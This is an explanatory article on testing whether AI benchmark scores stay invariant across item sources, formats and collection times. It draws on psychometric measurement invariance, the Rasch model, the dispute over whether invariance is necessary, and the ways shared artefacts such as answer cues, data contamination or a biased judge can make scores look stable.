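# Invariance testing of AI benchmark scores across item sources, formats and collection times

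## What it means to test a benchmark score for invariance

An AI benchmark is a set of items that researchers use to compare AI models. Each item is a question or task with a rule for scoring the answer. A program or a judge marks the model's answers, and the marks add up to a score, usually the percentage of items the model got right. To test a score for invariance, researchers divide the items into groups, or pose the same items in more than one way, and check whether the results stay the same. Benchmark developers often offer stable results as evidence that a benchmark measures the ability in its title.

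*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (short answers to grade-school word problems) and a metric (the answer must match the reference exactly). Anyone can inspect the task and the metric, but people can only infer mathematical reasoning from the answers. Psychologists call such a property a construct. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, defines a construct as a general attribute that testers cannot observe directly and try to measure through items that depend on it. The capabilities that benchmarks name, such as coding ability or factual reliability, are constructs.

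Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the named construct. It is a property of the interpretation more than of the test. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they are more cautious about treating it as a measure of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A score of 90% can therefore be good evidence that a model answers grade-school maths questions well but poor evidence of its logical reasoning.

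*Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators should commit to a theory of capability, contrasts two meanings of "capability". In classical test theory, a capability is average performance on a fixed set of items. In item response theory (IRT), it is a hidden, continuous ability, and the chance of a correct answer depends on that ability and on properties of the item, such as its difficulty. Under the classical definition, a new set of items defines a new quantity, so a different score on the new set doesn't contradict the original score. An invariance test therefore makes sense only if we assume that different items can measure the same capability.

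### Splits by source, format and time

A split is a subset of the items, or one version of the same items. To split a mathematics benchmark by source, one could take half the problems from an old examination and ask teachers to write the other half. The source can affect scores in subtle ways. Bean and colleagues mention the AIME, an American mathematics contest without calculators, whose setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Results on its problems would not predict results on problems with larger numbers.

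A split by format poses the same question in different ways. For example, the tester can ask "What is the capital of Australia?" with four options or with a blank to fill in. A split by collection time groups items by date, such as contest problems from the year before and the year after a model's training data ended. The usual worry with this split is contamination, meaning that the training data included test items or material close to them. In all these comparisons, the tester has to keep the harness constant. The harness is the software and settings through which a model receives the items and returns its answers. If it changes, the tester can mistake its effect on scores for an effect of source or date.

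Many benchmarks already contain the items needed for an invariance test. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 33.6% rely on a single source of items. Multiple-choice items appear in 40.0% and free-response items in 46.4%.

### Scores, ranks and the difficulty of items

"The results stay the same" can mean score invariance, where each model gets the same score on every split (within a stated margin), or rank invariance, where the models keep the same order while their scores change. The table gives invented percentages for three models on two benchmarks, each with items from two sources.

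| Model | Benchmark X, source 1 | Benchmark X, source 2 | Benchmark Y, source 1 | Benchmark Y, source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 65 | 72 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 55 | 71 | 71 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 70 | 72 |

On benchmark X every model loses 15 points and the order survives, so ranks are invariant and scores are not. On benchmark Y no model moves by more than two points. With a margin of three points the scores are invariant, yet the order has reversed. (With 200 items per source, a score of 71% has a standard error of about three points, so the reversal on Y could easily be luck. Rank comparisons among near-equals need error bars before anyone reads much into them.)

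A little algebra explains why the two come apart. Write the score of model $m$ on split $k$ as

$$s_{mk} = a_m + b_k + c_{mk}$$

where $a_m$ is the model's general level, $b_k$ is how easy the split is for everyone, and $c_{mk}$ is whatever advantage this model has on this split in particular. Subtract one model's score from another's on the same split and $b_k$ cancels. A split that is harder for everyone therefore cannot change the order; only the $c$ terms can. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use a fuller decomposition of this type for AI agents, with the harness as one of the conditions. They estimate reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the share of the variation in observed standing that reflects lasting differences. For a model and its harness taken as one system, the ranking has a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, depending on the benchmark.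 For the underlying model, across harnesses, it is 0.148 to 0.841. Some models do better with some harnesses, and that is a $c$ term.

Real cases resemble both halves of the table. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, review the evidence on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy drops sharply under even small changes to the images, but the order of models carries over to many other image-classification problems, so they limit the claim of progress to rankings. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scores changed little relative to the gap between models, but rankings shifted. Its developers scored 15 models under three wordings of the prompt. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 across the wordings, against a spread of 0.242 between the best and worst models, yet some models moved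 by as many as seven places. The average Kendall's tau between wordings was 0.683. This statistic is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation. Roughly one pair in six therefore swapped order, mostly in the middle of the ranking.

The relative difficulty of items can also change while total scores stay the same. Suppose every model gets the same total with and without answer options, but the questions that nearly all models solve with options are the ones they miss without them. Scores and ranks would both pass a test of invariance, although the points come from correct answers to different questions. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, looked for a related problem in real data. They ranked six models by overall performance, collected 20 answers per model to each item, and flagged items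 on which weaker models beat stronger ones by more than sampling error should allow. The share of items flagged depended on which models were tested. On GSM8K, it was 3.79% when all six models came from the Qwen2.5 series, which is no more than their 5% threshold could produce by chance, and 28.13% when the six came from a mix of families.

Checking this requires a record of each item's content, the test conditions, the model's response and the mark. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), every benchmark run produces such records, but evaluators routinely discard them once they have the totals. Outsiders can therefore test ranks far more easily than items. Psychometricians also have a stricter notion, measurement invariance, which compares test-takers at equal levels of the construct being measured.

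### A benchmark paper that makes the checks

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) reports several such comparisons for one new benchmark. The benchmark is designed to measure teamwork in eight dimensions, with 30 tasks for each. In every task, the model joins a small team in which a scripted teammate causes a problem, for example by pressing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a fact that the others need. To separate teamwork from general ability, each model also attempts every task alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it solves that way count towards its teamwork score. The ranking has 24 entries because six of the 18 models were also tested at a high reasoning setting.

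Wu and colleagues say that scores should "mean the same thing on new tasks and on a new run". To test this for new tasks, they released 160 of their 240 tasks and kept 80 private. The two sets rank the 24 entries in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88, and the scores differ by 2.7 points on average. A tau of 0.88 means that about 17 of the 276 possible pairs of entries are in the opposite order, including the top two on the public tasks. At default settings, Gemini 4 Argon leads on the public tasks with 78.7, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 76.9. On the private tasks, Astra leads with 75.8 and Argon comes third with 72.7. The 95% intervals extend four to six points either side, so the data do not separate the two, but a high tau does not guarantee the same winner. Wu and colleagues conclude that the sets are of similar difficulty, and they intend to use the private score to detect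 contamination or tuning to the public tasks. The private score will become more useful for this only once developers have had the public tasks for a while.

For new runs, each test was repeated three times with different random seeds. Only 80% of individual tests gave the same verdict all three times, but scores from different seeds correlate at 0.98 or more because averaging over many tasks removes most of the noise. Repeating a test shows how much of the score is due to chance. It is a weaker check than the others because the item source, format and collection date stay the same.

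The source check compares 94 tasks from real-world records, such as accident reports and clinical cases, with 146 from existing benchmarks and datasets. Wu and colleagues scored every entry on each group separately, in the seven dimensions that contain both. Tasks built from benchmarks are harder by 10.4 points on average, but the two rankings agree with a tau of 0.93. This is the benchmark X case from the table, where score invariance fails and rank invariance very nearly holds. They infer that "the source changes how hard a task is, not which model does better". This assumes that if the two groups measured different things, the ranking would depend on the mix.

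That premise is doubtful, because two groups of tasks can measure different things and still rank models alike if the models that are good at one are also good at the other. Wu and colleagues find that a public index of general capability accounts for 85% of the variance in their scores across 17 models. Their partial answer is that the benchmark picks up something more than general capability, since Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 are within a point of each other on that index but 11 points apart as teammates. The source check cannot settle whether that something is teamwork. Both groups of tasks use the same live partners, the same judges and a scripted teammate, and any effect of these on the ranking could appear in both groups.

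The split is also coarse. When Wu and colleagues divide the sources more finely, frontier models beat the average model in every family except negotiations, which supply the tasks on handling conflict. Nemotron 3 Ultra ranks seventeenth of the 18 models overall but has the highest score on conflict. Model rankings can therefore agree almost perfectly between two large groups and still be quite different in a smaller one. This does not prove an effect of source, because the negotiation tasks differ from the others in subject as well as source.

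Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmark articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% presented any evidence for construct validity, even though an appeal to the realism of the tasks could count, and 35.2% included a comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena. Only 16.0% compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which are needed to distinguish a real change of rank from noise. These figures are approximate because most articles had a single main reviewer and agreement on a double-read sample was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

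Developers who argue for validity from stable results have to justify several inferences. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish generalizing from a benchmark's items to more items of the same sort, to other benchmarks for the same task, and to the task as people generally understand it. Agreement between splits is evidence for the earlier inferences, but they hold that the last depends mostly on conceptual argument. Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates how that last inference can fail with a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs and whose internal checks find no problems, but whose items came from a popular tutorial site that was in the top-scoring models' training data. Its scores are reproducible, but they measure memory for particular solutions. The same models may well lead on every part if the items are split by topic or length, so agreement between those splits would not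 show that the benchmark measures coding ability.

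## The invariance principle in measurement theory

Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests of people, worked on this problem long before AI benchmarks existed. Suppose pupils in two countries sit the same mathematics test and one country's average is ten points higher. Its pupils may know more mathematics, or the translation may have made some questions easier for them. We can't tell which from the averages, but we could by comparing pupils who are equally good at mathematics. If their answers still differ by country, something other than mathematics is affecting the scores.

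### The definition

The psychometricians Mellenbergh (1989) and Meredith (1993) gave this idea its usual formal statement. Let $X$ be a test-taker's responses, $\theta$ the level of the construct, and $V$ the group or condition. Measurement invariance holds when

$$P(X \mid \theta, V) = P(X \mid \theta)$$

for every value of $\theta$ and $V$. In words, at equal levels of the construct, the distribution of responses is the same in every group. Someone who already knew a pupil's mathematical ability would learn nothing more about the pupil's likely answers from hearing which country the pupil came from.

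Groups can differ in ability and still satisfy this definition. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig et al., 2023) stresses that invariance makes scores comparable but not necessarily equal. Without invariance, scores can differ between groups of equal ability. They can also be equal when ability differs, for example because a harder translation cancels out one country's advantage.

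$V$ can be, for example, a country, a year, a way of collecting answers or, for AI models, the developer or the language of the prompt. Meredith's version requires the equation to hold for any variable that could divide the test-takers, including variables that nobody recorded. Researchers can only check the variables they have, so "this test is invariant" always means "invariant with respect to the groups we compared".

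### Four levels of invariance

Nobody observes $\theta$, so researchers have to test the definition through a model of how responses depend on it. For scores on a continuous scale, the usual choice is the factor model

$$x_{ig} = \nu_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,\theta + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

where $x_{ig}$ is the score on item $i$ of a test-taker in group $g$. The loading $\lambda_{ig}$ is the number of points that one more unit of $\theta$ adds. The intercept $\nu_{ig}$ is the expected score of a test-taker whose $\theta$ is zero, and the error $\varepsilon_{ig}$ collects everything else that affects the score on that item. Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance, and each adds a requirement to the level above it in the table.

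| Level | What has to be equal across groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which construct | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the construct varies with other variables, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also the groups' average levels of the construct |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The same as under scalar invariance |

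Comparing averages requires equal intercepts. Suppose a subtest scored out of 100 has a loading of 10 in both countries, but an intercept of 50 in one and 45 in the other. An extra unit of ability raises the expected score by ten points in either country, so researchers can compare how much ability rises with each additional hour of teaching. But pupils of equal ability in different countries will differ by five points on average, and anyone who compares the countries' mean scores will mistake that gap for a difference in mathematical ability.

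Researchers usually test the levels in order. They fit the model separately in each group, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, and check whether the model fits considerably worse at any step. Under a common rule of thumb, the comparative fit index, which measures fit from 0 to 1, may drop by about 0.01 per step. Survey data often fail the test when the intercepts are forced to be equal. In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt (2025) tested six questions about trust from the European Social Survey, which covers 39 countries and more than half a million respondents. He found some support for metric invariance across countries and none for scalar invariance. When scalar invariance fails, many researchers settle for partial invariance, in which as few as two items keep equal loadings and intercepts, or for approximate invariance, which tolerates small differences.

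Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip the strict level, since it adds no new comparison. That reasoning suits rating scales better than benchmarks, whose developers commonly mark each item right or wrong. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance is not enough to compare average ability when items have only two outcomes. For example, suppose a model solves an item whenever its ability plus some normally distributed noise exceeds a threshold of 0. With an ability of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, it succeeds 84% of the time. If the standard deviation doubles, it succeeds 69% of the time, although its ability, the loading and the threshold are unchanged. With right/wrong marking, noise moves the score towards 50% instead of averaging out.

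### Rasch's invariant comparison

Around 1960, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed that a comparison of two people should not depend on which test items they answered, and that a comparison of two items should not depend on which people answered them. Similarly, the difference between two people's heights should not depend on which ruler we use.

He also found a model with this property. If test-taker $m$ has ability $\theta_m$ and item $j$ has difficulty $\beta_j$, the chance of a correct answer is

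$$P(X_{mj}=1) = \frac{e^{\theta_m-\beta_j}}{1+e^{\theta_m-\beta_j}}$$

The logarithm of the odds of success is then $\theta_m-\beta_j$, measured in units called logits. The difference between the log-odds of test-takers $m$ and $n$ on the same item is $\theta_m-\theta_n$ whatever the item, because the item's difficulty cancels. Ability likewise cancels from the difference between one test-taker's log-odds on two items.

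One consequence is easy to check by counting. Take only the items that exactly one of two test-takers answers correctly. If their answers are independent once ability and difficulty are given, the share of those items that goes to $m$ is

$$\frac{e^{\theta_m-\beta_j}}{e^{\theta_m-\beta_j}+e^{\theta_n-\beta_j}} = \frac{e^{\theta_m}}{e^{\theta_m}+e^{\theta_n}}$$

and again no difficulty remains. Under Rasch's model, that share should therefore be the same on old items and new ones, or on easy items and hard ones, up to sampling error. An evaluator doesn't have to estimate how hard any item is.

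The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that all items separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. More flexible IRT models give each item its own discrimination $a_j$, so the log-odds become $a_j(\theta_m-\beta_j)$. The gap between two test-takers is then $a_j(\theta_m-\theta_n)$, which is larger on items with higher discrimination. As long as every $a_j$ is positive, the stronger test-taker is still more likely to answer each item correctly. Under these IRT models, evaluators can therefore expect the order of AI models to carry over from one set of items to another, but not the gaps in log-odds.

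"Invariance" also has a representational sense, in which a statement about measurements is meaningful only if it stays true under every permitted change of scale. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails this test because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 degrees, does not.

### From groups of people to groups of items

Most research on measurement invariance concerns different people answering the same items. In benchmark splits, the same models usually answer different groups of items, so only part of the theory applies.

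The invariance principle carries over best when the split is by format. Each question then exists in two versions, so an evaluator can check whether it is equally hard in both for models of equal ability. Leitgöb and colleagues count time points and methods of data collection among the conditions that $V$ can represent, and a change from multiple choice to free response is a similar kind of condition. The four levels of invariance apply with little change.

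When a benchmark is split by source or date, the items differ between splits. A contest problem from 2025 need not be as hard as one from 2023, so it makes no sense to require equal intercepts. Rasch's condition still applies. One ability per model and one difficulty per item should account for the results on both splits. If an evaluator estimates the models' abilities separately from each split, the two sets of estimates should agree up to sampling error and a shift that is the same for every model.

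The reversal also removes the need to adjust for differences in ability. Pupils in two countries may differ in ability, and researchers have to adjust for this before they can attribute a score difference to the test. When the same models answer both splits, a difference between the splits cannot come from the test-takers. The drawback is that there are few test-takers. Bratt had 546,954 respondents, while Wu and colleagues had 18 models for their teamwork benchmark, far too few to estimate a loading and an intercept for each of 240 tasks. Evaluators of AI models therefore often have to compare totals or use very simple statistical models such as Rasch's. They can also divide the test-takers into groups, such as model families, and directly apply the methods used for people. These include tests for differential item functioning (DIF), where an item is easier for one group than for another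 of equal ability.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), who criticize the invariance requirement, show that metric and scalar invariance amount to an additive model in which each parameter, suitably transformed, is the sum of an item effect and a group effect, with no interaction between them. This description fits both designs. For splits, the counterpart is the equation $s_{mk} = a_m + b_k + c_{mk}$ with every $c_{mk}$ equal to zero. The sum has to hold on the ability scale, but not necessarily for percentages.

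### Two worked examples

Suppose the Rasch model is true, every item on an easy split has a difficulty of 0, and every item on a hard split has a difficulty of 1. The Rasch formula then gives the expected scores of two AI models with abilities of 1 and 2.

| | Easy split | Hard split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 1 | 73% | 50% | −23 points |
| Model with ability 2 | 88% | 73% | −15 points |
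| Gap in percentage points | 15 | 23 | +8 points |
| Gap in logits | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both raw scores fall, so score invariance fails by any reasonable margin. Invariance in Rasch's sense still holds, because each model has the same ability on both splits and the hard split is exactly 1 logit harder for both. Of the items that only one of the two models solves, the stronger model solves 73% on either split. The weaker model loses more points because the relation between ability and percentage is curved, so the same step of 1 logit lowers the score by 23 points in the middle of the scale but by 15 points nearer the top. An evaluator who looks only at percentages might wrongly suspect that the weaker model had memorised some of the easy items.

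In the opposite case, the averages are stable but invariance fails. For example, model A scores 80% on one split and 60% on another, while model B scores 60% and 80%. Both splits average 70%, and if they are the same size, both models also total 70%. A developer who compares only the split averages will report perfect stability. In logits, however, A leads by 0.98 on one split and trails by 0.98 on the other, and no single ability for each model can produce both results. With 20 items per split, the 40-point swing in A's lead over B has a standard error of about 20 points, so chance could still explain it. With 100 items per split, the standard error is about 9 points and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

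Even a clear failure like this has several possible causes. Perhaps A's training data included one source and B's included the other. Or one split may contain algebra and the other geometry, and A may be better at algebra. In that case, the items may be fine and the mistake is to treat mathematical ability as one quantity. In *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables*, Sterner, Pargent and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize the standard factor-analytic test because its results don't explain why invariance fails. They suggest this may be one reason researchers so rarely run it.

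### The dispute over whether invariance is necessary

Many psychometricians regard invariance as a condition for comparing groups. Leitgöb and colleagues write that comparisons are valid only if researchers measure the same phenomenon in each context. They argue that without scalar invariance, researchers who compare countries' average attitudes cannot tell a real difference from one produced by the questionnaire. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2025) reports that psychologists rarely test for invariance and describe the tests poorly, and that violations were frequent in the comparisons it examined.

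Robitzsch and Lüdtke deny that invariance is a prerequisite. They point out that an average can be well defined even when its parts differ. A drug can have an average effect although it helps some patients more than others, and one group can likewise be ahead on average although its lead varies from item to item. They also argue that the items of a questionnaire are usually fixed. If researchers always use the same five questions, it doesn't matter to them that using only four would give a different result, and dropping a question changes the concept anyway. Finally, an item may favour one group because of something the test is meant to measure. Algebra is part of mathematics, so removing the algebra items because A does unusually well on them would make the test a worse measure of mathematics.

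Robitzsch and Lüdtke's most technical objection concerns what to do after invariance has failed. Suppose three items are harder for one group of models than for another by 0, 0 and 3 logits. An evaluator can conclude that the groups are equally able and that one item is biased by 3 logits. But the data fit just as well if the first group is 1 logit weaker and the items deviate from that gap by −1, −1 and +2. Partial invariance amounts to choosing the first explanation, because fewer items deviate, while averaging the three gaps gives the second. Leitgöb and colleagues cite simulations in which partial invariance performs well under various conditions. Robitzsch and Lüdtke reply that most such simulations start from data with a few badly biased items, as the method assumes. In their experience with cognitive tests, the deviations are more often spread over many items in roughly a bell curve.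 The choice between the two explanations therefore depends on a guess about how bias is distributed, which data from only a few items can rarely confirm or rule out.

In *Non-Invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue that a main reason invariance tests fail in international surveys of values is that the response scales have fixed ends. When nearly everyone in a country picks the top of the scale, the answers vary little, and this alone changes the correlations between items. Right/wrong items have the same problem. If 95% of test-takers solve one item and 50% solve another, the correlation between the two cannot exceed 0.23, whatever the items measure. A failed test therefore does not prove that respondents in different countries understood the questions differently. Welzel and colleagues prefer to check whether a measure relates to other variables as theory predicts, and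 they find that failed invariance tests make no difference to those relations.

Two groups of researchers replied. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, object that factor models for ordered categories already account for the ends of the scale. The first worked example supports this objection, because the uneven losses in percentage points disappear when the evaluator uses logits. It also partly supports Welzel and colleagues, because an analyst who treated the percentages as an ordinary continuous scale would have found an interaction that isn't there. Meuleman and colleagues add that the proposed alternative is circular, because if a measure means different things in different countries, its correlations with other variables are not comparable either. They give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially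 distort the conclusions.

Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, are more conciliatory, agreeing that a single tool can mislead when the data break its assumptions. But they use simulations, earlier research on intelligence and response styles, and World Values Survey data to argue that a biased measure can still show the correlations that theory predicts. Welzel and two of his co-authors maintained their position in a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration that differences in group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. The proof does not settle the reply about ordered categories, because it matters which model the analyst fits.

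Part of the disagreement is about what a construct is. In a reflective model, the construct causes the answers, so answers to good items should correlate. In a formative model, the items add up to the construct by definition. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, which a researcher can measure by adding up units of beer and wine even if beer drinkers rarely drink wine. Welzel and colleagues think that values are formative, but Meuleman and colleagues reply that they have not given enough theoretical grounds for this. An AI index that averages law, medicine and coding questions can be a formative summary of useful skills, which doesn't require one ability behind all of them, whereas a claim about "reasoning ability" is reflective. Stanford AIMS Lab's definition of validity is also reflective, since it requires that the construct exists and that variation in it causes variation in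 the scores.

How much of the objection applies to benchmarks also depends on the claim. Robitzsch and Lüdtke are right that reporting that a model solved 430 of 500 fixed problems requires no invariance. Their argument from fixed items does not apply when a developer claims a general capability, because the developer is then predicting results on items outside the benchmark. If a different sample of suitable items would reverse the order of two models, the original order is poor evidence about which has more of the capability.

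Bratt compared each country's simple averages on the trust questions with factor scores that corrected for the detected non-invariance. The two were practically indistinguishable at the country level, although the simple averages could make the results look more precise than they were. This is reassuring for descriptions of countries, but it transfers poorly to AI models. A country's score averages over many people, whose individual quirks partly cancel, while a model is a single test-taker whose quirks stay in its score. *The Mismeasure of Culture*, another critique of the requirement, traces invariance standards to concerns about fairness in high-stakes selection of individuals and argues that their assumptions are usually irrelevant to comparisons between societies. Choosing one model from a leaderboard is much closer to selecting an individual. Meredith considered strict invariance essential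 for comparing individuals.

Critics and some defenders agree that passing an invariance test is not sufficient to show that scores are comparable. Robitzsch and Lüdtke, who accept invariance tests as a screening tool, warn that the tests detect items that function differently from the rest but typically miss a bias that affects all items together. This is because, in the factor model, a condition that lowers each item's score by $\lambda_i d$ changes the expected score to $\nu_i + \lambda_i(\theta - d)$, which is also what a fall of $d$ in the construct would produce.

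Bratt looked for a real case of this kind in the European Social Survey. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one round replaced interviews with self-completed questionnaires. Without an interviewer to impress, respondents would probably report less trust, even if they trusted others as much as before. Bratt used this known change to check whether an invariance test would reveal the problem, and concluded that measurement invariance does not guarantee equivalent measurement.

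## How a shared artefact makes scores look invariant

Bratt could look for the effect of self-completed questionnaires because only some countries in that survey round had adopted them. If every country had switched, the same distortion would have affected them all, and comparing countries could not have revealed it. Benchmark splits often share a distortion in this way. A shared artefact is something other than the construct that affects scores in the same way on every split being compared. It can add many points to a model's score without creating any difference between splits.

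### Why the artefact cancels

Write the score of model $m$ on split $k$ as

$$s_{mk} = b_k + \lambda_k\theta_m + \gamma_k N_m + e_{mk}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's capability and $N_m$ is how much it benefits from the artefact, for example how readily it picks up a cue to the right answer. The weights $\lambda_k$ and $\gamma_k$ are the strength of each influence on that split, $b_k$ is again the ease of the split, and $e_{mk}$ is chance error. The difference between one model's scores on two splits is then

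$$s_{m1}-s_{m2} = (b_1-b_2) + (\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\theta_m + (\gamma_1-\gamma_2)N_m + (e_{m1}-e_{m2})$$

When the artefact has the same weight on both splits, $\gamma_1-\gamma_2$ is zero and $N_m$ drops out of the difference between the two scores, however large it is. If the splits are also equally easy and equally sensitive to the capability, the scores differ only by chance error and look stable.

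Comparing model ranks across splits doesn't reveal a shared artefact. The gap between models $m$ and $n$ on split $k$ includes the term $\gamma_k(N_m-N_n)$, so the artefact can rank the less capable model first. If the weights $\gamma_k$ are equal across splits, the same model ranks first by the same margin on every split.

For example, suppose model A can solve 50% of the items on every split. Each item also contains a cue (perhaps the correct option tends to be the longest) that gives A the answer to 40% of the items it can't solve. A therefore scores 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 70% on every split. Model B can solve 60% of the items but doesn't use the cue.

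| | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 2 with the cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (can solve 50%, uses the cue) | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Model B (can solve 60%, ignores the cue) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A's lead over B | +10 | +10 | −10 |

A developer who compares the two original splits finds exact score invariance and rank invariance, but identifies the wrong model as more capable. The error becomes visible only when someone removes the cue.

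More generally, a model that can solve a share $p$ of the items, and gets a share $q$ of the rest right from the cue, scores $p+(1-p)q$. If the cue is stronger on one split than on the other, the gap between the scores is $(1-p)(q_1-q_2)$. Removing the cue lowers model A's score by 20 points, but it would lower the score of a model that can solve 90% of the items by only 4, because the cue can help with only the remaining 10%. The same artefact is therefore harder to detect in the strongest models.

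The cue also makes real differences look smaller. If the model can solve a share $p_1$ of one split and $p_2$ of the other, with the same $q$ on both, its scores differ by $(1-q)(p_1-p_2)$. Suppose A can solve 50% of familiar problems and 30% of unfamiliar ones. With the cue present and $q = 0.4$, it scores 70% and 58%, so a drop of 20 points looks like a drop of 12. A developer who set a wide equivalence margin might report that the capability carries over to unfamiliar problems.

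Adding items doesn't solve the problem. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly describes the response to a single item as the sum of three parts, one due to the construct, one due to an irrelevant cause and one specific to that item. The item-specific parts average out over a long test, but the effect of a cause shared by many items does not. Quadrupling the number of items halves the chance error in A's score, but the cue still contributes 20 points.

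Stanford AIMS Lab also distinguishes causes that evaluators can observe from hidden ones. For example, many language models prefer certain answer positions, but evaluators can see where the correct option is and shuffle the options. If nobody knows what the irrelevant cause is, a single benchmark can't separate it from the construct. A model that scores 70% on every split could be able to solve 70% of the items, or it could be able to solve only 50% and gain the other 20 percentage points by exploiting a cue.

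### Where shared artefacts come from

Almost anything that developers keep constant across splits can carry an artefact. Researchers have caught several of the following in real benchmarks.

- The same person or language model writes all the items. Habits of phrasing, or a particular way of inventing wrong options, can then help the same models on every split.
- One answer key, or one set of conventions for writing it, covers every split. If the key contains a systematic mistake, models that make the same mistake gain points everywhere.
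- One judge marks all the free-response answers. A judge that favours long, confident answers gives extra points to the models that write them, whatever the source of the question.
- One harness runs all the tests. If its software fails to recognise answers in a certain layout, a model that uses that layout loses points on every split.
- All the items come from source material that leaked into the training data, like the tutorial site in Stanford AIMS Lab's coding example.
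- Every split looks like a test. A model may have practised on exam-style questions so much that it does better on them than on the same problem in an ordinary request.
- The developers apply the same filtering rule to all the items. If they choose items so that a reference set of models averages 60% on each split, similar models will score about 60% on each split, whatever the items measure.
- Scores are near the ceiling. When a model solves nearly everything, its scores have no room to differ, and the same happens near zero.

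Unlike the other mechanisms, a ceiling adds no undeserved points. It makes the comparison uninformative, because a model that scores 98% on both splits might still be much better at one kind of problem than the other.

Equal scores can also come from two different artefacts that inflate both scores by the same amount. Suppose model A can solve 50% of the items on both an old and a new split. The old items leaked into its training data, and it answers 40% of the rest from memory. The new items are too recent to have leaked, but a language model wrote their wrong options, which are so poor that the correct one stands out, and A uses this cue to answer 40% of the rest. A scores 70% on both splits, and the developer may conclude that contamination is not a problem. A difference in difficulty can also hide the leak. The scores would still match if the new items had no cue but were easy enough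 for A to solve 70% of them.

Testing more models is a reasonable defence against offsetting artefacts, because the two effects would have to be equal for every model to stay hidden. A model that had never seen the leaked items but noticed the odd options would rise from 50% to 70%, which would reveal the problem. Testing more models works less well if they have similar training data and therefore similar weaknesses. It doesn't work at all against an artefact with equal weight on both splits, because the effect cancels separately for each model.

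### Agreement needs more than several methods

Scientists trust a result more when they reach it in several ways, and philosophers call such a result robust. The population biologist Richard Levins described this strategy for mathematical models in 1966. Every model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications, so he suggested treating the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on any one simplification.

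The philosopher Wimsatt points out in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) that if each of $m$ methods fails with probability $p_0$, and their failures are independent, they all fail together with probability $p_0^m$. Three methods that each fail 20% of the time would therefore all fail together only 0.8% of the time. But if a shared artefact makes all three fail in 10% of cases, and their other failures are independent, they all fail together about 10.1% of the time, even though each method still fails 20% of the time. Adding more methods that share the artefact cannot bring this below 10%.

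Wimsatt warns of "illusions of robustness" when supposedly independent tests are not independent. His main example concerns group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, and nearly all implied that it rarely matters in nature. But in Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, it was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction. The models differed in most of their simplifying assumptions, but each included at least three of the same five, and five models included all five. Those five assumptions were unrealistic, and each one worked against group selection.

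Some builders of these models were sympathetic to group selection and others were sceptical, but they still made the same mistakes. Separate teams of benchmark developers can likewise share an artefact, for example by using the same language model as a judge. Wimsatt allows methods to have some things in common. He quotes the psychologist Donald Campbell, who wanted different measures of a quantity to be as independent as possible in their irrelevant components. For a benchmark, this means splits should measure the same capability and differ in as much else as possible.

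Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized Levins's proposal in 1993. According to Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), they argued that models can't be independent if they share a biological assumption by design. If that assumption produces the result, finding the result in one model makes us expect it in the next. Orzack and Sober also held that deriving a result from several sets of assumptions provides no new evidence about the world. The philosopher Lehtinen agrees that it provides no direct evidence, but replies that real models have many other results, and evidence for those can indirectly support the robust one.

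The complaint about missing evidence is weak when applied to benchmarks, since running an AI model on new items produces new observations. The complaint about independence is more serious, because splits of one benchmark usually share a developer and a scoring method, and their errors are therefore probably related.

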